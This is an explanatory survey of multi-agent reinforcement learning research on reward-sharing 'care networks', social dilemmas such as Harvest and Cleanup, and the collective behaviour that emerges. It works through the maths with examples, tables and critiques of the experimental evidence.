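# Social relations among learning agents and the collective behaviour they produce

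## Learning agents, relations and collective behaviour

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), a branch of machine learning, several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment at the same time. Each program, called an *agent*, observes the environment, acts, and changes its behaviour according to a numerical reward. Computer scientists have let such agents share rewards since the early 2000s. *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath, 2022) described this sharing as a social network in which a number on each tie gives how much one agent's training depends on another's success. Other researchers have since used such networks in games where agents can gain by acting selfishly and can punish one another.

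### How one agent learns

Take a single agent first. At each time step the environment is in some state *s*. The agent picks an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state *s′*, and the agent receives a reward *r*. The rule by which it picks actions from what it observes is its *policy*. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

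E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], where γ lies between 0 and 1.

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, divide the methods into two families. Value-based methods keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*, and correct it after every step. The best-known of them, Q-learning, uses this correction:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

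α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. Suppose an agent values an action at 2, takes it, earns a reward of 1 and lands in a state whose best action it values at 5. With γ = 0.9, the new evidence is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 2 to 2.35. Over many repetitions, these corrections carry the value of a reward back to the earlier choices that led to it. Policy-gradient methods, the other family, adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when they lead to high returns. Most experiments with Harvest and Cleanup, two games described below, use policy-gradient methods with a neural network as the policy.

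### Why several learners are harder than one

Q-learning provably converges on the correct values for a problem with finitely many states and actions, given a suitable learning rate. The proof requires that the same action in the same state always has the same probability of leading to each outcome. A second learner breaks this condition because it is part of the first agent's environment and its behaviour changes as it learns. For example, walking to a patch of apples stops being safe once a neighbour has learned to fire at visitors. This is called non-stationarity.

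Learning becomes even harder as the number of agents grows. Five agents with eight actions each have 8⁵ = 32,768 joint actions at every step, and twenty agents have more than 10¹⁸. An algorithm that models joint actions soon has too many to handle, while one that ignores the other agents faces an environment that keeps changing as they learn. However, Du and colleagues report an argument by Leibo and others that a growing population can, under some conditions, push each agent out of mediocre habits it would otherwise have settled into.

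Much also depends on whether the agents' rewards agree or conflict. In a team, all agents receive one common reward, and the difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out whose action earned it. In a purely competitive game, one agent's gain is another's loss. Mixed-motive games lie between the two. Each agent has its own *individual reward* (what the environment gives it), and these rewards partly agree and partly conflict.

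### Whose reward, whose company, whose experience

Researchers draw social relations among agents as graphs, with agents as points and relations as lines, but the same graph can represent three quite different experiments.

In a *care network*, a line from agent *i* to agent *j* means that *i* trains partly on *j*'s reward. In an *interaction graph*, a line means only that two agents can meet and play, and it does not change how each values its own reward. Work on cooperation in networks, such as *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), uses interaction graphs. In an *experience-sharing network*, a line means that one agent receives what another has seen or learned. A star with one agent, the hub, at its centre could therefore represent a population in which the outer agents train partly on the hub's reward, one in which they can play only with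 the hub, or one in which they can share experience only through the hub.

A care network needs more than lines, because care comes in degrees. The *care weight* w_ij is the number for how much agent *i* values agent *j*'s reward, and the weights together form a matrix. For three agents it might look like this:

| | Reward of agent 1 | Reward of agent 2 | Reward of agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 values** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
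| **Agent 2 values** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 3 values** | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Each row holds one agent's weights. Agent 1 gives agent 2's reward the same weight as its own and agent 3's reward no weight. Agent 2 counts only its own reward, so the relation between agents 1 and 2 is one-way (w₁₂ = 1 but w₂₁ = 0). Agent 3 gives its own reward full weight and agent 1's half weight. The simplest way to turn these weights into a training signal is a weighted sum of rewards, r̄_i = Σ_j w_ij r_j, called the *relational reward*. "Caring" refers only to this weighting of rewards. If the environment gives the three agents rewards of 2, 4 and 6, their relational rewards are 2 + 4 = 6, 4, and 1 + 6 = 7.

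Agents are purely self-interested when the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and they form what Haeri and colleagues call a communitarian society when every entry is one. Haeri and colleagues compared six societies of three agents, each described by such a matrix. Instead of using the sum, they raised each reward to the power of its care weight and multiplied the results. With this product, agent 1 in the example above would train on 2 × 4 = 8, but on 0 whenever agent 2 earned nothing, no matter how much agent 1 earned.

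The direction of the arrows is easy to misread because each arrow points from the agent that cares to the agent it cares about, while the reward travels the opposite way. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine test games, describes sharing as giving, with each agent keeping a share *s* of its reward and splitting the rest equally among the others. For *n* agents, the matrix has *s* on the diagonal and (1 − s)/(n − 1) everywhere else. This matrix is symmetric, so it is the same whether it records giving or caring. In an asymmetric network the two matrices differ, and swapping rows for columns reverses who cares about whom.

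An agent's *degree* is the number of neighbours it has in a graph. Its *betweenness* is how often it lies on the shortest paths between other agents. A *clique* is a group in which every member has a tie to every other. In a star of five agents, the hub has degree 4 and lies on the shortest path between all six pairs of outer agents. Each outer agent has degree 1 and lies on none of the shortest paths between others, and no three agents form a clique. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) uses these concepts to build care networks. The agents value their direct neighbours, or fellow members of a clique of three, or whoever lies on the shortest path to the agent with the highest betweenness.

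### An early test of shared experience: SAPIENS

*Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (2022), by Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues, is the best-known experiment on experience sharing among reinforcement learners. In its system, SAPIENS, ten agents play a crafting game in which they combine two elements to make a third and earn more reward the further they extend the chain. Each agent plays in its own copy of the game and stores its experience in a memory. At the end of an episode, it copies, with a set probability, a sample of that memory to each of its neighbours.

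One task had two paths, and a player who followed either to its end got only a middling prize. To do better, the player had to stop partway and combine the two. A group succeeded if at least one member found the combination. Fully connected groups never did, while groups in a ring succeeded in 20 per cent of trials and groups in a "small world" (mostly local ties, with a few long ones) in 30 per cent. A dynamic network, in which agents work in pairs and occasionally visit another pair, reached 65 per cent. Fully connected groups may have failed because agents with similar experience tend to get stuck in the same place. In an easier task, sharing with everybody made each agent's memory more varied but the group's pooled memory less so, and in the two-path task the fully connected groups also had an unusually uniform pool. However, the dynamic network's lead over ten agents that shared nothing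 was not statistically significant, and sharing brought no benefit on a task with a single path to the prize.

*Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024) tested the same question with language models, and dynamic connectivity again did best. With GPT-3.5 agents, however, the advantage over full connection appeared only when the experimenters made copying automatic, because the models copied one another badly. Two reviews, *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) and *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), conclude that the best network depends on the task.

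A follow-up paper by several of the same authors casts doubt on the network itself as the explanation. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and refine programs that decide who sends what to whom, based on what each agent already knows. The best program beat the best standard scheme by 37 per cent. They then replayed the top programs' schedules with the same senders, receivers and timing, but with random content. The average number of elements discovered fell from 88 to 67, no better than for agents that shared nothing. These agents follow a model of human choice and do not learn from reward, so the result does not carry over directly to MARL. It does show that a network can appear to cause a success that came from the content sent through it.

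In SAPIENS, each agent had its own world, so none could take anything from another. Conflicts of interest arise only when agents share a world.

### Social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Harvest and Cleanup

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. The standard miniature is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose, each in ignorance of the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. With typical payoffs (the row player's first):

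| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting gives 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extends the idea to games with many players and many steps. Players must earn a higher reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and higher than they would by cooperating among defectors. Defecting must also earn more than cooperating when few others cooperate (*fear*), when many do (*greed*), or in both cases. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both fear and greed.

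Harvest is a dilemma in which agents can exhaust a shared resource. They move around a grid collecting apples worth 1 each, and apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby. In the version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test games, a missing apple returns with probability 0.025 per step if at least three apples remain within a radius of two squares, 0.005 if two remain, 0.001 if one remains, and 0 if none remain. The average wait is therefore 40, 200 or 1,000 steps, and an apple with no others nearby never grows back. An agent alone has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the game is nearly over, but an agent in a group has a reason to eat it sooner, because another agent may eat it first.

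Cleanup is about work that earns no direct reward. Apples grow in an orchard, but waste builds up in a river or aquifer some distance away, which slows their growth and stops it entirely above a critical level. Agents can remove a little waste at a time, but only at short range, so an agent that cleans has to leave the apples to the others. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, each episode begins with the waste just above the critical level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans.

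Both games also let agents fire a beam at one another. Its effect differs between versions, which matters when comparing results. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the beam imposes a fine. In Gao and Ventresca's version of Harvest, firing reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, a hit removes the target from Cleanup for 50 steps. The beam makes *sanctions* possible, meaning actions that reduce another agent's reward in response to what it did. But the rules don't limit the beam to punishing wrongdoing, so an agent can also use it to clear a rival away from the apples.

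Learners that train only on their own reward do badly in both games. Guo and colleagues report that such agents average a return of 0 in Cleanup, compared with 970 when all train on one common reward and 1,780 when each values another's reward half as much as its own. In the open version of Harvest, the averages are 67 for selfish agents and 420 under a common reward. The incentive to defect is fear in Harvest, where a single defector strips patches bare and makes restraint pointless, and greed in Cleanup, where an agent does best in the orchard once enough others clean.

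### Emergent behaviour and the single training run

Group behaviour is *emergent* when no one programmed it and it appears only through the agents' joint learning. The rules of Cleanup don't assign anyone to clean, but when Hughes and colleagues gave five agents a penalty for getting ahead of the others, the groups learned solutions in which two agents did most of the cleaning. Emergent behaviour can still be explained and controlled. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) traces the movement of a simulated swarm back to the responses of its individual members. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) introduces a method that learns a reward from ratings of collective outcomes and uses it to steer the group towards goals such as equality or peace.

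Chance affects the outcome, because every *training run*, or seed, starts from fresh random settings, and early accidents can decide which agent takes which role. Gao and Ventresca trained each of their populations five times. In Cleanup, when agents cared about fellow clique members, at least one clique member became a full-time cleaner in every run, but which member did so varied. An observer who saw only one run might well have attributed the role to that agent's position, when chance had decided it. In Harvest, the hub of a star whose agents cared about their neighbours learned to fine agents that depleted the apples in only two of the five runs.

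Five runs are better than one, but they still give only a rough estimate of how often a pattern occurs. If it appears in two of the five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its underlying rate runs from about 5 to about 85 per cent. Even if it appears in all five, the true rate could be slightly below 50 per cent.

This bears on two larger claims about relations among learning agents. The first is that relational structure makes a population more predictable, so that someone who knew the care network could predict which roles will appear and perhaps who will fill them. The second is that we can learn about social norms, the shared standards that people follow and enforce on one another, from the behaviour this structure produces, such as a hub fining those who over-harvest. How much of a population's behaviour do its relations determine? When agents punish one another, are they following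 a norm or only optimising a reward function?

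## How caring about another agent's reward changes a game

A care weight changes the number an agent learns to maximise, and so changes the game the agent is in effect playing. It doesn't change the environment, so apples grow back at the same rate whatever the agents value.

The idea comes from interdependence theory in social psychology, which Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in *Interpersonal Relations* (1978) to explain why people often depart from the predictions of game theory. The rules of a game fix a *given matrix* of payoffs. Each player adjusts these payoffs according to how much the other person's outcome matters to them, and acts on the resulting *effective matrix*. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) applied the theory to learning agents, with the environment's reward as the given matrix and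 the reward used in training as the effective one. Gao and Ventresca start from the same theory in their work on care networks.

### The weight at which cooperation pays

Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by c = 1 and raises its partner's by b = 5. An agent with care weight w trains on r_i + w r_j, its own reward plus w times its partner's. The table shows its payoffs at three weights.

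| | w = 0 (given) | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 4 | 4.4 | 6 |
| **Only the agent cooperates** | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Only the partner cooperates** | 5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| **Both defect** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever its partner does, the agent does better by defecting at w = 0.1 and by cooperating at w = 0.5. Cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by c and raises its partner's by b, which the agent values at wb. The agent therefore does better by cooperating when wb > c, or w > c/b, which is 0.2 here. Below this threshold, caring about the partner's reward reduces the advantage of defecting but doesn't change the agent's best choice.

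The weight an agent puts on another agent's reward changes the game only for the agent that has that weight. If agent 1 cares about agent 2's reward and agent 2 cares only about its own, agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 defects, and they receive rewards of −1 and 5 from the environment, respectively.

This example has a single threshold because cooperating lowers an agent's own reward and raises its partner's by fixed amounts, whatever the partner does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these amounts depend on the partner's action. Against a cooperator, an agent does better by cooperating only if w is above 2/3 (3 + 3w > 5). Against a defector, w only needs to be above 1/4 (5w > 1 + w). Between these values, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, as in the game of Chicken. Two agents that care about each other equally, at w = 0.5, can therefore settle into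 unequal roles, and the weights don't determine which agent cooperates and which defects.

### When care reaches only some of those affected

Agents in a group often can't choose whom their actions help. Suppose an agent has k neighbours and must treat them all alike, either cooperating with every one at a total cost of kc or with none. If it values only m of them, cooperation adds wmb to its relational reward, so it needs

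w > kc / (mb).

With four neighbours and the same costs and benefits as before, the threshold is 0.2 if the agent values all four, 0.4 if it values two, and 0.8 if it values one. With six neighbours and one tie it is 1.2, so the agent would have to value that neighbour's reward more than its own. A tie strength that makes cooperation worthwhile when an agent values all its neighbours may therefore be too weak when it values only some. At w = 0.5, an agent with four neighbours gains 6 by cooperating if it values all of them but loses 1.5 if it values only one.

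The result depends on the agent being unable to treat its neighbours differently. If it could help only the one neighbour it values, it would do so at any weight above 0.2, and the group would show favouritism instead of general cooperation.

### The smallest transfers that resolve a dilemma

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) worked out how little reward players need to share to resolve a dilemma in games that a payoff table can describe. The players agree before the game to hand over fixed shares of whatever they earn. A transfer from j to i thus creates a care tie from i to j. The researchers count a dilemma as resolved when cooperation is every player's best choice, whatever the others do.

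The smallest transfers can be found by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Given the game's payoffs, the program solves for the shares of reward that each player keeps and gives away, which must add up to one. For each player and each combination of the others' choices, one inequality ensures that the player gains nothing by defecting after the transfers. Three players need 12 such inequalities, and n players need n × 2ⁿ⁻¹. The program maximises the smallest share that any player keeps. On a laptop, it took 86 seconds for 17 players, and each extra player roughly tripled the time.

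The effect of caring about another agent's reward depends largely on who affects whom. In one family of games, a player gets a reward of 1 by defecting, or gives a partner a reward of 3 by cooperating. The table shows how much of its reward each of 20 players can keep while cooperation remains the best choice.

| Who benefits from a player's cooperation | Kept if all must share equally | Kept if players choose whom to share with |
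|---|---|---|
| Only the next player in a cycle | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Everyone in a ring, near neighbours most | 0.14 | about 0.43 |
| Everyone equally | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| The hub of a star, or from the hub everyone | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the cycle, each player needs to share only with the one player whose cooperation benefits it. One tie per player is enough because it leads to the only other player affected by that player's choice, whereas the agent with four neighbours and one tie had three others to help at its own expense. A sparse care network can work well if its ties connect the agents that help or harm one another.

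In the star, the hub's reward is the limiting factor, because the hub must divide it among all the outer players to give each a reason to cooperate. The outer players have reward left over after contributing what is needed, and they can pass it to the hub or to one another. The same minimal transfer can therefore lead to quite different final distributions.

A share of 0.14 sounds close to selflessness partly because each player divides its reward among so many others. With 20 players sharing equally, each keeps 3/22 of its reward and gives 1/22 to each of the others, so it values another player's reward a third as much as its own. This ratio equals the cost of cooperation divided by its benefit and doesn't depend on the number of players. The share kept falls as the group grows because transfers come out of the giver's reward. Care weights in training don't have this constraint, so an agent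 can give weight to others' rewards without reducing the weight on its own.

Equal sharing can also leave players unable to divide up roles. Willis and colleagues constructed a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two cooperate. Equal sharing treats the three alike, so it can't determine which one should defect. Unequal transfers can, although each player then keeps only 3/11 of its reward. Cleanup poses a similar problem, since some agents have to clean while others harvest, and an asymmetric care network might determine those roles where a symmetric one would not.

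If independent parties adopt the scheme as a contract, they need a common currency and binding agreements, and some will not want to sign. In Chicken, for example, a player that expects the other to give way has no reason to pay for its cooperation. A designer who sets the training rewards avoids these difficulties, but the agents must still discover by trial and error what is obvious from the payoff table.

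### Thresholds for agents that learn

*The selfishness level* is a measure from game theory that starts from a different kind of sharing. Each player receives, on top of its own reward, α times the total reward of the group. The level is the smallest α at which the best outcome for the group becomes an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its choice alone. For two players, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, derived the formula

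α = (T − R) / (2R − T),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. If T is no greater than R, the level is 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5 and R = 3, it is 2. Because the group total includes the player's own reward, this puts a weight of 3 on its own reward and 2 on its partner's. That is a care weight of 2/3, the threshold already found for an agent facing a cooperator.

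Cooperation can be an equilibrium without being the best choice whatever the other agent does. In a game with payoffs of 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1.5 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, the selfishness level is 1/2, equivalent to a care weight of 1/3. Just above this weight, neither of two cooperators gains by defecting. But neither of two defectors gains by switching to cooperation until the weight passes 0.6, so agents that have learned to defect may keep doing so.

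Roesch and colleagues extended the measure to two-player games with many steps by computing α at every state where the players face a dilemma and taking the highest value, so one state with a large temptation sets the level for the whole game. In Cleanup and Harvest, they set α by hand instead of calculating it, and found that α = 100 clearly raised the group's reward in both games, averaged over five runs. This is a care weight of 0.99, so the agents almost share a common reward. The experiment supports heavy sharing but doesn't test whether the selfishness level predicts how much sharing agents need.

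Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured a threshold in learning agents. They first trained agents on their individual rewards, adding players one at a time up to seven. In Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five runs, while groups of five to seven stripped the patches. With more players, each bears a smaller share of the future loss from taking an apple now. They then made the agents share rewards equally, raising the amount shared in steps to find the level at which the agents would abandon the selfish behaviour they had learned.

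In Harvest this happened when an agent kept 29 per cent of its reward, and so valued each other agent's reward 0.4 times as much as its own. The average group reward was then 540, up from 295 at the previous step, where the care weight was a third. In Cleanup the estimated threshold was one step higher, between 0.4 and 0.5. That estimate is fragile because it relies on treating a difference with a p-value of 0.06 as real. Under the conventional limit of 0.05, the estimate for Cleanup would also have been 0.4.

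The threshold also depends on what the agents have already learned. When agents started with the skills of a lone player and no history of selfish play in a group, they learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing, though more slowly. The measured thresholds therefore reflect the sharing needed to break a selfish habit, which may be more than is needed to prevent one.

In a third game, sharing rewards brought no benefit. Five agents ate mushrooms of several colours, some of which rewarded only the eater and some of which rewarded everybody. Eating a mushroom made more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent would have done best in the long run by eating the kind that rewarded everybody. Agents that learned from scratch in the full group failed to discover this because the benefit arrived many steps later, and a care weight doesn't give an agent the foresight to anticipate it.

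### One number per agent: social value orientation

Psychologists describe how people divide resources between themselves and others by their *social value orientation*. The measure is usually an angle: 0° for someone who counts only their own reward, 90° for someone who counts only other people's, and 45° for someone who gives equal weight to both. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, turned the angle θ into a training reward:

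r_i cos θ + r̄ sin θ, where r̄ is the average reward of the other agents.

With two agents, the care weight is the tangent of the angle, so the threshold of 0.2 corresponds to about 11°. An agent with a negative angle is competitive and gains when others lose. In a care matrix, this method makes all the off-diagonal entries in an agent's row equal. It can represent how much an agent cares about others but not whom it cares about, so it cannot represent the targeted ties that let players in the cycle keep three quarters of their reward.

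McKee and colleagues instead gave each agent a target angle and reduced its reward in proportion to the gap between that target and the actual division of rewards. An agent with a target of 45° therefore lost reward whether it was behind the others or ahead of them. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest. In some populations all agents had the same angle, while in others the angles varied around an average. The table gives the average total reward for some of these populations.

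| Average angle | Population | Harvest version | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | Identical | 666 | 1 |
| 45° | Mixed | 764 | 6 |
| 75° | Mixed | 1,168 | 1,939 |
| 90° | Identical | 1,553 | 564 |

The paper's comparison in favour of diversity is uneven. The identical populations had angles of 0°, 45° or 90°, so the results don't show how an identical population at 75° would have done. At 45°, the only average angle shared by identical and mixed populations, the two hardly differ. Most of the increase in reward came from a high average angle. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles was associated with slightly higher median rewards in Harvest when the average angle was high, but there was no such effect in Cleanup.

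The evidence on individual behaviour is clearer. In one successful population per game, agents with higher angles more often left the last apple uneaten, stayed further from other agents, cleaned more, and went to clean while apples were still in view.

Madhushani and colleagues asked whether varied orientations could produce useful training partners. They trained agents with different angles in games modelled on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, cooperation earns the highest reward, but only if the partner cooperates too. Agents with different angles behaved differently in every game. The researchers then trained a selfish agent against these partners and tested it with new ones. In games like Chicken and Stag Hunt, the selfish agent learned to adapt to its partner and did better with some kinds of new partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned one fixed response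 and did badly. This makes sense, because a selfish agent that can't influence its partner should defect against everybody.

### Randomised preferences and the formation of teams

Care weights can also vary during training. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), Bowen Baker drew a new care matrix at random for each episode and gave the agents only uncertain information about it. An agent might value another's reward in one episode and be indifferent to it in the next, without knowing for sure whether that agent cared about its reward in return. Always helping a particular agent is therefore of little use, and an agent does better by watching how others behave and responding accordingly.

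Baker's agents learned to return cooperation, and they formed teams. A matrix with unequal entries gives an agent reason to prefer some partners over others, which a single angle per agent does not. Because randomisation keeps changing the matrix, agents have to work out their allies from behaviour. This makes the teams a better example of emergence than teams formed under a fixed matrix, which a designer can build in by deciding who values whom. It also means that a map of who cares about whom in one episode would not be enough to explain how the agents play.

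### Does sharing invite free-riding?

Reward sharing is supposed to stop free-riding, but it can also encourage it, as Zhao and colleagues (2022) reported in simulated group hunts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, free riders reason that they will benefit if others produce a good and won't if others don't, so either way they are better off contributing nothing. A care weight adds other people's benefit to this calculation.

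One cause is the credit-assignment problem, which also arises in teams. An agent that trains on everyone's reward receives a signal even when it does nothing. Suppose seven agents' individual rewards fluctuate independently and by the same amount. The variance of an agent's training reward is then proportional to 1 + 6w². With full sharing (w = 1), the variance is seven times that of a selfish agent, so the agent needs about seven times as much experience to detect how its own action affected its own reward. At w = 0.4, it needs only about twice as much.

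This may explain why moderate sharing can work better than a common reward. In experiments by Willis and colleagues, agents that started without selfish habits did best in both Harvest and Cleanup when they shared only as much as the measured threshold required.

Extreme altruism creates its own problems. Kelley and Thibaut noticed that when two people each try to maximise the other's outcome, both would often do better if one of them followed their own interest. McKee and colleagues found something similar in populations of pure altruists, where most agents supported the group while a few specialised in collecting apples. On a scale from 0 (one agent gets all the reward) to 1 (all agents get equal rewards), these populations scored 0.29 in Harvest and 0.41 in Cleanup, while mixed populations averaging 75° scored 0.76 and 0.87. The collectors look like free riders, but if no one collected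 apples, there would be no reward for the other agents to care about.

Whether such a division of labour is exploitation depends on how the sharing works. After Willis and colleagues introduced sharing in Cleanup, one agent in a recorded run cleaned full-time. It picked no apples but received part of the reward for every apple the others picked. If sharing is a real transfer, the cleaner itself receives reward, whereas in a care network it would learn from the others' success while its individual reward stayed at zero.

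If two agents value each other's rewards as much as their own, a weighted sum gives the same relational reward for a split of 10 and 0 as for 5 and 5, so it doesn't capture the inequality. Several papers from 2026 therefore add fairness to altruism. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines the two preferences in games with many steps. Demir and Aydın (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, consider agents in unequal positions, for whom equal rewards may not be fair. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, apply altruism to the logarithm of each agent's payoff. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 20, so the same gain counts for more when it goes to a poor agent than to a rich one.

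## Reward-sharing networks: six societies of three agents

Haeri and colleagues set every care weight to 0 or 1 and varied only whose rewards each agent valued. Each of the three agents can value or ignore each of the three rewards, including its own, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible weight matrices. They chose six and named each after a kind of human society. Hossein Haeri first described the six networks in a three-page solo paper in 2021, calling the results preliminary. Haeri and colleagues posted the full paper in July 2022.

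The design drew on two ideas about primates. Primates learn in the company of individuals they relate to, and the size of the neocortex seems to limit how many relations one animal can maintain. Haeri and colleagues concluded that agents, too, should share rewards with only a few others. A society of three agents is too small to test the second idea, because an agent that shares rewards with two others is already sharing with everyone.

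### Three landmarks and one slow agent

The agents are solid, elastic objects that move around a simulated plane with three landmarks. The landmarks are fixed, while the agents start each episode at random positions. Haeri and colleagues limited Agent 3's possible actions, so it moves more slowly than the others and may not reach a landmark before the episode ends.

An agent's individual reward at each step depends on its distance d from the nearest landmark:

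r = exp(−d² / 0.1) if d < 0.2, and 0 otherwise.

An agent earns 1 per step at the centre of a landmark, 0.90 at a distance of 0.1 from the centre, 0.67 just inside the edge, and nothing just outside it. An agent can earn the reward at any landmark, so two agents at the same one would both earn it if there were room for them.

The formula contains no penalty for collisions. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) included one in a similar landmark task, where the agents also shared a single reward for covering all the landmarks. Without this penalty, agents can shove one another freely, and shoving became the main way to both harm and help agent 3.

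Haeri and colleagues trained the agents with MADDPG, the algorithm that Lowe and colleagues introduced in the same paper. During training, each agent has a *critic*, a neural network that estimates future reward from what all the agents observe and do. The agent uses these estimates to improve its policy, but the policy needs only the agent's own observations, so the agents can act without their critics after training.

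MADDPG suits a care network because each critic can learn from a different reward. Haeri and colleagues replaced each agent's individual reward with its relational reward. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), few researchers still use MADDPG because newer methods often perform better, but many have adopted its centralised critic.

The table gives the six care matrices. Each cell lists the weights one agent puts on the rewards of agents 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

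| Network | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survivalist** | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **Communitarian** | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| **Authoritarian** | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **Collapsed authoritarian** | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **Tribal** | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| **Collapsed tribal** | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

In the authoritarian network, agents 1 and 2 value their own rewards and agent 3's, while agent 3 values only its own. In the tribal network, each agent values its own rewards and those of the next agent in a cycle. In the collapsed versions, agents no longer value their own rewards, except for agent 3 at the top of the authoritarian hierarchy. The researchers trained each network for 500,000 episodes, then averaged rewards over 5,000 test episodes.

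### From shoving to helping

In the survivalist network, agents 1 and 2 easily learned to reach landmarks, while agent 3 earned little, partly because it was slow. Agent 3 collected some reward by chance early in training and then lost part of it, although it had not become any slower. Haeri and colleagues attribute the loss to agents 1 and 2, which had learned to push agent 3 away from a nearby landmark when it was in their way.

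In the communitarian network, pushing was used to help instead. In one test episode, agent 2 pushed agent 3 close to a landmark and then went to another, while agent 1 kept clear of both. On average the three agents earned similar individual rewards, with agents 1 and 2 earning less than in the survivalist network. The matrix treats agents 1 and 2 alike, so it doesn't determine which of them will help. According to the 2021 paper, the agents divided the landmarks based on their starting positions and capabilities, so the helper may have varied between episodes.

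In the authoritarian network, one or both of the fast agents helped agent 3 reach a landmark before going to their own. In the collapsed version, they helped agent 3 but earned very little themselves. Afterwards they either stayed close to it, apparently making small corrections to its position, or wandered away.

The reward formula is enough to explain this behaviour, which Haeri and colleagues describe as extreme subservience. Moving agent 3 from the edge of a landmark to the centre raises its reward from 0.67 to 1, and agents 1 and 2 get relational reward only from agent 3. Once agent 3 is at the centre, they cannot raise its reward further, so they lose nothing by wandering.

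The tribal network gave all three agents comparable rewards. In its collapsed version, agent 3 earned more and the other two earned far less. Agent 2, which valued only agent 3's reward, hovered near agent 3 even after agent 3 had reached a landmark. Agent 1 did badly because only agent 3 valued agent 1's reward, and agent 3 was too slow to help.

The evidence for helping consists of average rewards and videos. The researchers don't say in what share of episodes a fast agent pushed agent 3 to a landmark, or how much of agent 3's reward came from being pushed. The averages fit their account, but could also result from a fast agent merely staying out of the way.

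### Adding rewards or multiplying them

Haeri and colleagues considered the weighted sum, Σ_j w_ij r_j, and the weighted product, Π_j r_j^(w_ij). In the product, a reward with a weight of 0 becomes a factor of 1 and has no effect (taking 0⁰ as 1). They report that the product "performed much better", but give results only for the product.

In one example of the communitarian network, agents 1 and 2 are each at a distance of 0.1 from a landmark, and agent 3 is at 0.3. Their individual rewards are 0.90, 0.90 and 0. The table shows how each agent's relational reward changes if agent 2 leaves its landmark to fetch agent 3.

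| Situation | Distances | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 stays at its landmark** | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 1.81 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 leaves to push agent 3** | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **All three have arrived** | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.71 | 0.74 |

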